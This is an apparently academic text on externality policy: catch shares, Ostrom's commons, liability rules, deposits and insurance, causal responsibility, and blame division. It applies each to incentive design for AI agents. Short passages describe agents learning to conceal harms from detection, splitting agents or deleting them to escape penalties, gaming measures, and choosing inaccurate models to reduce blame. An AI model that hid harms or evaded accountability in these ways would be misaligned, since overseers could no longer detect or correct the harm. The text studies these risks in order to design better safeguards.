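The effect of catch shares on fish stocks is less certain. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) examined 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had adopted tradable shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, fisheries with tradable shares were about half as likely to be collapsed as the others.

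Governments may have chosen healthier or better-run fisheries for catch shares, which would produce the same pattern. Costello and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only similar ecosystems and species and by following each fishery over time, but these methods can't remove every difference in management. Catch is also an imperfect measure of how many fish are left, because it depends on the rules as well as the stock.

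*Can Catch Share Fisheries Better Track Management Targets?* (Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues, 2012) compared 345 fish stocks to separate the effect of catch shares from that of a cap on the total catch. Boats were overfishing 41 per cent of the stocks where managers limited only fishing effort, such as days at sea, 13 per cent of those under a fleet-wide cap and 9 per cent of those under catch shares. Most of the reduction in overfishing therefore seems to come from the cap. Neither a cap nor shares had a detectable effect on the amount of fish in the sea.

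Tradable shares can also concentrate the fishery among fewer people. In British Columbia, owners came to lease out most of the halibut quota, and the fishers who leased it paid much of the value of their catch in rent. This is a problem of fairness rather than harm to the stock, but it can reduce support for a scheme.

Discarding harms the stock directly. If the regulator counts only the fish that boats land, a crew can throw small fish overboard, usually dead, and fill its quota with more valuable ones. British Columbia's trawl fishery put an observer on every boat and counted discarded fish against the quota, which removes most of the incentive to discard.

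Catch shares don't protect a fish stock if the total catch limit is too high, as the collapse of Canada's northern cod shows. From the early 1980s the government divided the offshore catch among fishing companies. But its scientific advisers had overestimated the stock, as Walters and Maguire (1996) explain in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*. The advisers relied partly on how much trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups that the trawlers could still find. The government had to close the fishery in 1992.

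### Commons without taxes or tradable rights

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users managed a commons themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money. In the Turkish fishing port of Alanya, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones.

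Neither community had to estimate marginal damage. Their rules relied on things anyone could see, such as a cow on the pasture or a boat in the wrong place. Monitoring took almost no extra effort, because the fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there to object to an intruder. Ostrom found that long-lasting systems tended to have clear membership, rules made by the users and suited to local conditions, monitors who answered to those users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences.

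She also described fisheries and irrigation systems where self-management failed. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and found the principles well supported. The evidence consists mostly of case studies, which can't establish how often communities new to self-management would succeed. The people managing a resource also have little reason to protect outsiders. For example, reservoir polluters who governed themselves could agree on 10 and 6 units and leave the water users with all the damage.

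### What carries over to artificial agents

The conditions for success carry over better than the size of the effects. The Surat monitors failed because their readings had no consequences for the plants, and the charge in Aiersilan and Savitt's simulator failed because it fell on scripted agents that couldn't respond. An instrument needs an accurate measurement, a consequence that depends on that measurement and an agent able to change its behaviour. It also needs either a cap below what the agents would have done anyway or a charge large enough to change their choices.

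We can infer little about software from these percentages. A cut of 10 per cent reflects the cost of replacing boilers, cars and power stations. Andersson also found that Swedish drivers reacted about three times as strongly to a carbon tax as to an equal rise in the price of petrol, perhaps because taxes get news coverage and last longer. Neither difference would make a program trained on a numerical reward treat two equal losses differently.

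Agents may also lack the expectations that influence firms. French firms cut emissions while current permits were nearly worthless, apparently because they expected the law to last and later permits to cost more. An agent trained only on today's permit price would treat a worthless permit as no limit. A designer would have to include future prices in training to get the same foresight.

Agents' actions should be easier to monitor, because a platform can log everything an agent does on it without inspectors or deposits. But the log doesn't measure the harm those actions cause to others, which regulators also struggled to measure. The sulphur dioxide market had excellent emissions data for every chimney, yet it still allowed pollution to move to places where it harmed more people.

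Agents can adapt within a training run, so a sudden shortage need not last as long as it did in Los Angeles, and a planner can correct a loose cap in hours. But agents can also find the gaps in a measure faster. Fishing crews had to discover that discarding fish was profitable and then teach one another. A learner that tries millions of actions is likely to find an equivalent early in training, and copying its policy passes the behavior to every other agent at once.

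Copying agents also makes good evidence much easier to gather. Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for a decade to run one randomised trial, while a designer can put copies of the same agents under a tax, a cap and no rule. But copying undermines any rule that counts agents. The EU system exempts small sites, and RECLAIM exempted most plants that emitted less than four tons a year. These exemptions are reasonable because splitting a factory in two is expensive. The owner of a software agent, however, can split it into a hundred small ones that each fall below the threshold or claim their own free permits. A planner should therefore assign allowances to owners rather than to agents, and must be able to tell who owns which agents.

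## Liability after the harm

Liability charges only for harm that has occurred, whereas a tax or a permit applies to an act whether or not it does harm. Suppose a company keeps a chemical tank beside the reservoir, and the tank has a 5 per cent chance each year of leaking and doing 100 in damage to the water users. A tax equal to the expected harm would cost the company 5 every year. Under liability, the company pays nothing in most years and 100 after a leak, which also averages 5 a year.

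The tax requires an estimate of the risk in advance, while liability requires proof of the damage afterwards. In the economic survey *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) suggests that liability is better suited to ice on a pavement, because an injury is easier to measure than the risk from leaving the ice there. For other harms, such as a cancer with several possible causes, the risk may be easier to estimate than the source is to trace.

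### Strict liability and negligence

The table applies two liability rules to the tank. Under strict liability, the owner pays for every leak, while under negligence, the owner pays only if it inspected the tank less than once a year.

| Inspections | Cost of care | Chance of a leak | Care plus expected damage | Owner's expected cost, strict liability | Owner's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
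| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly | 2 | 5% | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Monthly | 5 | 3% | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Yearly inspections are best for society, and the owner chooses them under either rule. If care costs c and leaves a probability p(c) of a harm h, the best level of care for society minimizes c + p(c)·h. Strict liability makes the owner bear that whole sum. Under negligence, an owner who drops below the standard becomes liable for every leak, so expected liability jumps at that point. The remaining expected damage of 5 falls on the owner under strict liability and on the water users under negligence.

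A court needs more information to apply negligence than to apply strict liability, because it has to work out the best level of care and then find out how careful the owner was. It can't set a standard for things it can't observe, such as how attentively the inspector works, whereas strict liability gives the owner a reason to take care over those too. If courts sometimes misjudge care, owners tend to take more of it than is worthwhile, to avoid being found negligent.

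Negligence also fails to limit how much of a risky activity people do. Suppose the tank is worth 4 a year to its owner but costs society 7 a year even with the best care, so it shouldn't be there. Under strict liability the owner would remove it, but under negligence the owner inspects it for 2, keeps a profit of 2, and has a reason to install another. A designer who penalises an agent only for breaking a safety rule has the same problem, because the agent can follow the rule and still do the risky thing too often.

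With several polluters, however, negligence can produce the optimal outcome when strict liability does not. If the reservoir's two dischargers split the damage equally under strict liability, they discharge too much, because each pays for only half of the harm it adds. Suppose instead that a court sets standards of 6 and 2 units, and an agent that alone exceeds its standard pays for all the damage. At 6 units, agent 1 keeps its full benefit of 42. If it goes slightly over, it owes about 16 and keeps only 26, and discharging more leaves it with even less. If agent 2 exceeds its standard, its net benefit drops from 10 to about −6. Even if both went over and split the damage equally, each would pay more than 8 for an extra benefit of at most 8. Both agents therefore comply and pay nothing, and the outcome is optimal. But to choose these standards, the planner has to know both agents' benefits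 and the damage function, just as it would to set the right quotas.

Compensation can also make victims careless. If the water users recover every loss, they have no reason to buy a cheap filter. Courts can refuse to compensate victims who failed to take reasonable care. Shavell notes that both sides have the right incentives if the injurer pays the state instead of the victim, since the injurer pays for the harm and the victim still bears it. A designer can easily do the same in training by subtracting the penalty from one agent's reward without adding it to another's.

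### Liability or regulation

A planner could also require yearly inspections and fine anyone who skips them, whether or not the tank leaks. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when the people running an activity know more about its risks and benefits than the regulator does, because it lets them decide which precautions are worth taking. But a regulator may know more about some hazards, such as an invisible carcinogen.

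Regulation works better than liability when an injurer couldn't pay for the harm or probably wouldn't be sued. A company with few assets has little to lose from a large judgment, but an inspector can still shut it down.

The fourth consideration is administrative cost. Courts act only after an accident, while a regulator also has to check people who will never cause one, but each court case is expensive. By some estimates, the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. About half of its accident litigation concerns cars, and Shavell suspects that much of this litigation is wasteful, because drivers already have good reason to fear a crash.

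These considerations explain why the law mostly leaves everyday accidents to liability but regulates major health and environmental hazards directly. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both is generally better than using either alone, because liability helps when regulators lack information and regulation helps because injurers sometimes escape paying.

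### Undetected harm and limited wealth

If a court finds out about only one leak in four and charges 100 for each of those, the expected charge for a leak is 25. Skipping inspections then costs the tank's owner 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 a year on average, while yearly inspections cost 2 + 0.05 × 25 = 3.25, so the owner stops inspecting.

The court can correct this by charging more when it does detect a leak. If it detects a share q of harms of size h, the charge d has to satisfy q·d = h, so

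d = h / q.

If an injurer who causes a harm of 100 has only a one-in-four chance of being held liable, damages should be 100 / ¼ = 400. Shavell considers the chance of escaping liability the main good reason for punitive damages, which are payments above the harm. A firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay them, but a firm whose accident everybody noticed should not.

The multiplier works only if the owner can pay the multiplied damages. An owner with assets of 120 could pay for the harm from the leak, but not the full 400. It can lose at most 120, so its expected charge for a leak is 30. Skipping inspections then costs it 3, less than the 3.5 it would spend on inspecting, so it again skips them.

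Lawyers call an injurer who can't pay "judgment-proof". Limited wealth weakens liability even with perfect detection. Strict liability makes yearly inspections worthwhile for the tank's owner only if the owner has more than 40 in assets. Under negligence, more than 20 is enough, because inspecting removes the owner's liability entirely, while under strict liability it only halves the chance of having to pay.

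A tax on the risk avoids much of this problem, because its payments are small and regular. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million in harm. It could pay only a tenth of the damage after an accident, but it could easily afford a $10,000 tax in advance.

### Rare penalties in training

Liability deters people partly because they can think ahead. A company that has never had a leak still knows what one would cost, but an agent that learns only from its own rewards learns about a penalty only by receiving one.

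Suppose careless behaviour causes a serious accident once in 10,000 episodes. A training run of 1,000 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no accident, in which case the agent learns that carelessness carries no penalty. Estimating the average penalty to within about 10 per cent would take around a million episodes, because the penalty is nearly always zero and occasionally enormous.

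Common features of training have much the same effect as limited wealth:

- **Clipped rewards.** Designers often cut off extreme rewards to keep learning stable. Take the agent that gains 5 by dumping poison in a well and does 60 in harm. If the planner detects one dump in four, the right penalty is 240. If the training program cuts every penalty to 10, the expected charge is 2.5 and the agent keeps dumping.
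- **Short episodes.** If an episode ends after 1,000 steps and the harm appears at step 1,200, the agent never pays. A company that dissolves before the lawsuits arrive escapes in the same way.
- **Discounting.** With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 100 that arrives 500 steps later counts for about 0.66 when the agent acts. Offsetting this would take a penalty of about 15,000, which clipping would then remove.

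A designer with a good simulator can run the careless behaviour many times, estimate the expected harm, and charge the agent that amount when it acts, instead of waiting for an accident. This turns liability into a Pigouvian penalty. Where that isn't possible, the designer can reduce the noise by charging the average damage for each type of accident instead of the actual damage. As Shavell shows for courts, this preserves the incentive to avoid accidents, provided the average reflects any effect of the agent's care on how serious accidents are.

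The detection multiplier can also encourage agents to learn concealment during training. If the charge is 400 and the planner detects a quarter of all harms, an agent that learns to cut detection to an eighth lowers its expected charge per harm from 100 to 50. It will do so whenever hiding the harm reduces its reward by less than 50, unless avoiding the harm would reduce its reward by less than hiding and the remaining expected charge combined. A larger penalty strengthens the incentives for both care and concealment, so the designer has to make concealment harder to learn than care.

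### Discarded agents, deposits and insurance

Operators of deployed agents have another way to avoid paying for harm. Suppose an operator has 1,000 and each of its agents can cause an accident that does 400 in harm. The operator can pay for an accident in full. But if it divides the money equally among a hundred agents, each with its own account, and the planner can charge only the account of the agent responsible, the operator loses at most 10 per accident. It can then delete that agent and start another.

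The simplest answer is to charge the operator. When someone else did the harm directly, the law calls this vicarious liability. For example, employers often pay for accidents their employees cause, which gives them a reason to train and supervise staff. Charging the operator works less well when the operator has little money itself or the planner can't identify it.

The planner can demand a deposit before the agent starts work. A deposit of 400 covers the full harm, but it ties up money that a small, careful operator may not have. Compulsory insurance spreads the cost. If the insurer can observe care, it charges the tank's owner 10 without inspections and 5 with them, so the owner inspects. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured owner has no reason to inspect. The premium can still help by driving out activities that aren't worth their risk.

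### Evidence from wells, spills and subsidiaries

Companies have used small firms to escape liability. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and the small company illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined it $3.8 million, but by then it was worth only $32, and it never paid.

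Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tell this story and use data on chemical spills from 1987 to 1995 to check whether such cases were common. Some American states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites, while others required proof of negligence. In a simple comparison, states with strict liability had over twice as many spill injuries as similar states without it. But states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After accounting for this, Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability roughly halved injuries. This estimate is fragile because they used past spills to help predict which states would adopt the rule, and past spills may also predict later ones directly.

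In the published version of the study, Alberini and Austin (2002) again found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. The exception was small firms, which were associated with more releases in states with strict liability. Larger firms may have moved risky work to them, although the data can't show this directly.

A 1998 US Supreme Court decision provides a cleaner test of what happens when a parent company has less to lose. The decision made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up after insolvent subsidiaries, but changed little in regions where courts already protected parents this way. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in those regions with plants whose parents gained new protection. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution at the newly protected plants rose by 5–9 per cent relative to the others. Work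 on cleaner production processes fell by 15–17 per cent, while output showed no detectable change. The extra pollution came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, as one would expect if parents had previously worried about paying these subsidiaries' cleanup bills.

A 2008 ruling made some cleanup duties harder to escape through bankruptcy, so creditors of troubled firms stood to lose money from pollution. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), borrowing became more expensive for firms near bankruptcy that released the chemicals covered by the ruling, and these firms polluted less.

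Texas tested deposits and insurance in its oil and gas industry. An operator is supposed to plug a well when production ends, because an open well can contaminate groundwater, but many small operators went bankrupt and left the job to the state. In 2001–02 Texas failed to collect 68 per cent of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas producers, usually because the company had no assets left. From 2001 the state required every producer to deposit money or buy a bond, under which an insurer pays if the producer fails to clean up.

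The rule took effect for each firm when its annual licence came up for renewal, on a date set by its first application years earlier. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, used these dates to separate the effect of the rule from changes in the oil market. About 6 per cent of producers left at once, which raised the exit rate by roughly two thirds. These producers had 42 per cent more rule violations per well than those that stayed. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut oil production by about 4 per cent on average, while the largest fifth didn't change theirs.

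There were also fewer abandoned wells, blowouts and violations of water rules. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that water violations dropped among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, so a general improvement in the industry is unlikely to explain the drop. The published study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), reports that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rule therefore worked partly by changing who drilled, and a planner who looked only at how the surviving firms behaved would miss much of its effect.

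Most bonds elsewhere are too small to do this effectively. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that in 11 of 13 states, the required bonds are smaller than the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in 2019 that 84 per cent of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land were probably too low to cover the cleanup.

Fixed bond amounts also encourage large companies to pass old wells on to weaker ones. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026) summarises a working paper covering four states, which finds that large companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable firms and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing or at-risk wells,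 according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). A planner who sets deposits for software agents could likewise base them on the harm an operator's agents might do, and check the new operator when an agent is transferred.

### Liability for harm done by AI agents

Proposals for AI liability would apply to the people and companies behind the agents. A court's judgment takes money from a developer or operator but doesn't change the agent's rewards. The company then has to decide whether to retrain the agent, supervise it more closely, use it less or insure against the next case. A penalty during training changes what the agent learns, but it doesn't compensate anyone or stop another company from training a careless agent. Liability and training penalties can work together if the prospect of a rare, expensive lawsuit leads a developer to train its agents on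 frequent measurements of risk, which are much easier for them to learn from than rare lawsuits.

The law also has to decide whether the company that developed the agent or the one that operates it pays. The developer knows more about how it trained the agent and often has more money. The operator knows what the agent is doing and can switch it off. Charging only one of them could leave the other with too little reason to take precautions, unless their contract passes the cost on.

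The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), addresses harms so large that no company could pay for them. He proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe. Suppose one accident does 1 million in harm for every 1,000 that do 100. Ordinary damages of 100 do not cover the risk of catastrophe. Adding 1,000 in punitive damages for each small accident would make the company pay for the whole expected harm while it still has money. Weil also supports strict liability for especially dangerous AI development, and compulsory insurance.

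This is a sensible way to deal with limited wealth, but it gives up one of the main advantages of strict liability, because the court has to estimate how likely a catastrophe was instead of just measuring a harm that happened. If the true ratio is one in 10,000 accidents, the extra charge should be 100 instead of 1,000, and there may not be enough experience to know the ratio. A company would also have a stronger reason to hide small accidents if each one cost it 1,100 instead of 100.

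When several agents cause harm together, it is harder to find the company responsible. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, discuss a "problem of many hands", in which accountability is hard to trace through a large network of agents. They propose governing such networks through controlled markets with several layers of protection, since central oversight may not be possible.

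*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by how much common governance the agents have. The degree of common governance also determines which of the remedies for limited wealth are practical. When one organisation runs all the agents, a court can make it pay without working out which agent did what. When several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, the platform can require a deposit from each operator and keep the records needed to make a claim. On the open internet, agents may meet unknown counterparties without any central authority, so there may be nobody to hold a deposit and no identifiable operator to sue.

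## Dividing one harm among many agents

A court that can identify every operator and make each one pay must still decide how much of a joint harm each one owes. Tests of causation determine who is liable, and rules of division set the amounts. Courts apply both after the harm has occurred, so a division that looks fair then can give agents too little reason to hold back beforehand.

### Tests of cause

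Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails for the two agents who poisoned the well, because either drum alone would have caused the users' full loss of 60. By this test, neither agent caused the loss.

Lawyers have a less strict test, the "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) test, which Hart and Honoré proposed and Richard Wright developed. An act counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that act. Agent 1's drum was enough alone, and so was agent 2's, so under this test both agents caused the loss.

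Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test never defines "enough". He discusses a case of Wright's that resembles the reservoir. One firm discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to injure someone. The larger firm is clearly a cause. If it could only have discharged 15 units or nothing, the smaller firm is not a cause, because its 13 units never make a difference. But if the larger firm could have discharged 4 units, the smaller firm's 13 would have been decisive, and it counts as a cause under Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition. A planner therefore has to specify what each agent could have done before it can determine which agents caused the harm.

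Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility,

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six has a degree of 1. The poisoners have 1/2 each, because one of them would have to stop before the other's drum mattered. If ruining the well had taken both drums, each would have a degree of 1.

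Degrees of responsibility measure each agent separately and need not add up to 1. If the planner charges each poisoner their degree multiplied by the loss of 60, it collects 60 in total when either drum is enough to cause the harm and 120 when it takes both. Chockler and Halpern also distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew or should have known. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the shooter with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

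Counting changes gets harder when agents act many times. An agent could lower its degree of responsibility by taking more harmful actions if each counted as one more change needed to avert the harm. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) develops measures that prevent this. It also finds that agents' degrees of responsibility depend heavily on how cause is defined. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting two flaws in a standard definition changed the agents' degrees by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the measure.

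*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. If fish die only when two factories both pollute, both factories are responsible. But if an innocent prisoner escapes execution only when a clemency board and a governor both support him, and both refuse, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved him alone. This is a "responsibility gap", and the poisoned well has one too. Making agents act one after another closes some gaps, but not this one, since the first agent can't stop the second from dumping and the second can't undo what the first has done.

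### Shapley shares

The Shapley value does divide the total harm among the agents. Whichever drum goes into the well first adds 60 to the harm and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each agent 30. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the method to harms that depend partly on luck. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. To measure a set of cars' contribution, they keep those cars' actual behaviour and assume that every other car does its best to avoid a crash.

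| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Car 1 adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. Car 1's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares sum to 0.88 because a crash risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both cars had braked.

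That seems a reasonable verdict on the crash, but it is too weak as a charge. Suppose a crash costs other people 100 and the planner charges each car 100 times its share. If car 1 alone had braked, the crash risk would have fallen from 1 to 0.2, a benefit of 80 to other people. Its owner would have saved only 64, because the car's share would have fallen to zero. An owner who loses 70 from the delay would therefore tell the car not to brake, even though the benefit to others exceeds that loss.

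### Fairness properties that conflict

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that some of this trouble is unavoidable. They divide a group's shortfall, meaning the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it got, and consider four properties:

- **Efficiency.** The blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
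- **Symmetry.** Agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- **Invariance.** An agent that never contributes gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity.** If an agent changes its behaviour so that the group does better, and the others carry on as before, its blame doesn't rise.

No method can have all four properties. The Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity, so it can penalize an agent for improving, as in the following example. Agent 1 runs a treatment plant. Agent 2 can send its waste to the plant or to an emergency pond. The table gives social welfare.

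| | Waste goes to the plant | Waste goes to the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Plant on | 10 | 3 |
| Plant off | 0 | 2 |

Agent 1 leaves the plant off, and agent 2 sensibly uses the pond. This raises welfare from 0 to 2, but it also raises agent 2's Shapley blame from 1 to 3.5. With the plant off, agent 2 has nothing to correct, so its contribution is 0. If agent 1 first corrects its own mistake by turning the plant on, agent 2's use of the pond lowers the group's welfare by 7. Agent 2's blame is the average of 0 and 7, so all of it comes from a harm that would occur only if the plant were on.

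Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid where one agent steers and another can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first. Under the Shapley value, it received less blame with some inaccurate models than with an accurate one, so an agent trying to avoid blame would have a reason to plan with an inaccurate model.

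Blaming each agent for what it could have improved alone fixes this, but it brings back the problem of the well. In another experiment, four agents all took the wrong action, and the researchers varied how many had to switch to satisfy a constraint. When one switch was enough, the total blame exceeded the shortfall, since each agent could have fixed everything alone. When two were needed, no agent was blamed. The paper proposes a compromise called "average participation", which never assigns more than the shortfall and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. It leaves more of the blame unassigned when more agents have to switch.

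All this assumes that the planner knows how the agents behave. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour, the Shapley value typically assigned an agent too much blame. A cautious version never assigns an agent more blame than full knowledge would justify, but it assigns less as the uncertainty grows. Courts may like that trade-off, but a planner who uses blame to set penalties would deter less harm where it has the worst data.

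### Why fair shares don't restrain enough

In the reservoir example, two ways of dividing the damage give the same shares. At the optimum, the agents discharge 6 and 2 units and cause 16 in damage. Dividing the damage in proportion to discharge assigns 12 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2. The Shapley value averages the damage each agent adds over the two orders in which they could join. Agent 1 adds 9 if it joins first and 15 if it joins second, for an average of 12, while agent 2 adds 1 or 7, for an average of 4. The two methods always agree when damage rises with the square of total discharge, as it does here.

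Both methods charge agent 1 x1·(x1 + x2)/4. At the optimum, one more unit of discharge raises agent 1's bill by 3.5 if it comes from agent 1, and agent 2's bill by 2.5 if it comes from agent 2. Both increases are less than the marginal damage of 4, so both agents discharge more. They settle at about 6.17 and 2.97 units, a total of 9.14 instead of 8, and welfare is 35.2 instead of 36.

That loss is small, but it grows with the number of agents. Suppose many small dischargers replace the two large ones, with the same benefits overall. Each pays roughly the average damage per unit, X/4, which is half the marginal damage of X/2. Total discharge rises to about 10.7, and welfare falls to 32.4. Charging each agent for the harm it adds when the others' discharges are held fixed would restore the optimum, but those charges would add up to more than the total damage.

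The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this conflict is inescapable under certain conditions. He was writing about partners who share what they produce together, but the argument works equally well for a shared harm. It needs these premises:

- The agents' payments always add up to exactly the damage, whatever happens.
- The payments depend only on the total, because nobody can verify what each agent did.
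- Each agent chooses for itself, and they can't sign a binding agreement about their actions.
- At the optimum, each agent could do slightly more or slightly less, and benefits and damage change smoothly.
- The agents care only about their expected payoffs.

Suppose a planner finds a rule that keeps the agents at 6 and 2. If either agent discharges a tiny extra amount ε, it gains about 4ε and the damage rises by about 4ε. The planner sees only that the total is now 8 + ε, not which agent discharged more, so to deter both it has to raise each agent's bill by at least 4ε. The bills then rise by at least 8ε in total, while the damage rises by only about 4ε. With a hundred agents, the bills would have to rise by at least 400ε.

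The usual classroom proof compares slopes. Border points out in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* that this proof rules out only smooth payment rules, and that a partnership might choose a rule with a sudden jump. The argument with ε also covers rules with jumps.

*How to share it out* (2017) shows that a rule can divide the whole output and still bring out efficient effort if it can depend on some evidence of individual effort, such as a ranking of the partners. The reservoir's planner meters each discharge, which is better evidence than a ranking. It could charge agent 1 half the damage plus 4, and agent 2 half the damage minus 4. Each agent would also pay the other 2 for every unit it discharges above its optimal amount, and receive 2 from the other for every unit below it. The bills always add up to the damage. At the optimum they are 12 and 4, the fair shares, and one more unit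 costs either agent 4.

So the Shapley value gives weak incentives in the reservoir because it divides the damage fairly at every level of discharge, including levels that never occur in equilibrium, and not because of Holmström's theorem. Under the rule just described, if agent 2 stopped discharging, it would receive 3.5 and agent 1 would pay 12.5 for damage of 9. The planner also has to know the optimum to write this rule, which a proportional split doesn't require.

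Rasmusen (1987) drops the assumption that agents are indifferent to risk. If agents dislike risk, a team can fine one randomly chosen member after a bad result and divide the money among the others. The payments sum to zero, but every member still fears being fined. Standard learning agents maximise their average reward, so for them the chance of receiving a share of someone else's fine would offset the chance of paying one.

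### When only the total is measurable

Fertiliser from many farms washes into a lake, and a sensor in the lake can't distinguish one farm's runoff from another's. The USDA Economic Research Service discusses charging farmers for the runoff their practices are expected to cause, or issuing permits for it. Either approach requires a good model of how each farm's land drains.

Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed an ambient penalty, which charges every polluter the full marginal damage for each unit by which total pollution exceeds a target. In one version, each polluter also receives the same amount for each unit below the target. In the reservoir example, each agent would pay 4·(X − 8). Agent 1's bill rises by 4 with each unit it discharges, so it stops at 6 whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 likewise stops at 2. At this optimum, the total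 equals the target of 8, so neither agent pays anything.

Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to the scheme because the payments don't add up to the damage. If the total discharge is 9, the planner collects 8, while the extra damage is about 4. The planner needs to know only the measured total, the target and the marginal damage at the optimum. But each agent has to be large enough, or attentive enough, to notice that its own discharge changes the measured total.

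A simpler version fines every agent a fixed amount if the total exceeds the target. A fine of 10 is enough to hold the reservoir's agents at 6 and 2, since neither can gain more than 8 by discharging freely. But if they start at 10 and 6, the same fine won't bring them down to the target. Agent 1 would have to cut its discharge to 2 units, losing 32 to avoid a fine of 10, and agent 2 can't bring the total down to 8 even if it stops completely, so both pay the fine and keep polluting.

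An ambient penalty that also rewards agents for going below the target encourages collusion. If the reservoir's agents act together, every unit they cut below the target of 8 earns each of them 4, or 8 jointly. Agent 1 would cut to 2 units and agent 2 to zero, and they would collect 48 from the planner. Their combined payoff would be 66 instead of 52, but social welfare would be only 17. Without the reward, they have no reason to go below 8, and their joint penalty for going above it would be 8 per unit, so they stay at the optimum.

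Dropping the reward doesn't protect a careful agent from a careless neighbour. If agent 2's owner ignores the penalty and discharges 6 units, the total is 12, and agent 1 pays 16 although it did what it should have. With a hundred farms around a lake, one farm's extra unit costs every farm 4, so the planner collects 400 for about 4 in damage. Heavy rain could have the same effect. Farmers would object strongly, and some couldn't pay.

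A planner may get some of the benefit of an ambient tax without collecting it. Segerson and Wu (2006) treat the tax as a threat that the regulator carries out only if polluters fail to meet the target voluntarily. Polluters can then choose the cheapest way to meet the target. Whether voluntary compliance at the lowest cost is the only equilibrium depends on how the regulator designs the tax and whether it can apply the tax retroactively.

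### Team penalties for learning agents

A designer who trains all the agents has an easier problem than a government, because nobody pays the penalties. The designer can subtract the full damage from every agent's reward, and the deductions don't have to add up to the total damage, so Holmström's theorem doesn't apply. The drawback is the noise that any common reward brings. Two agents already poisoning a well can also both continue, if one stopping alone would leave the well just as poisoned.

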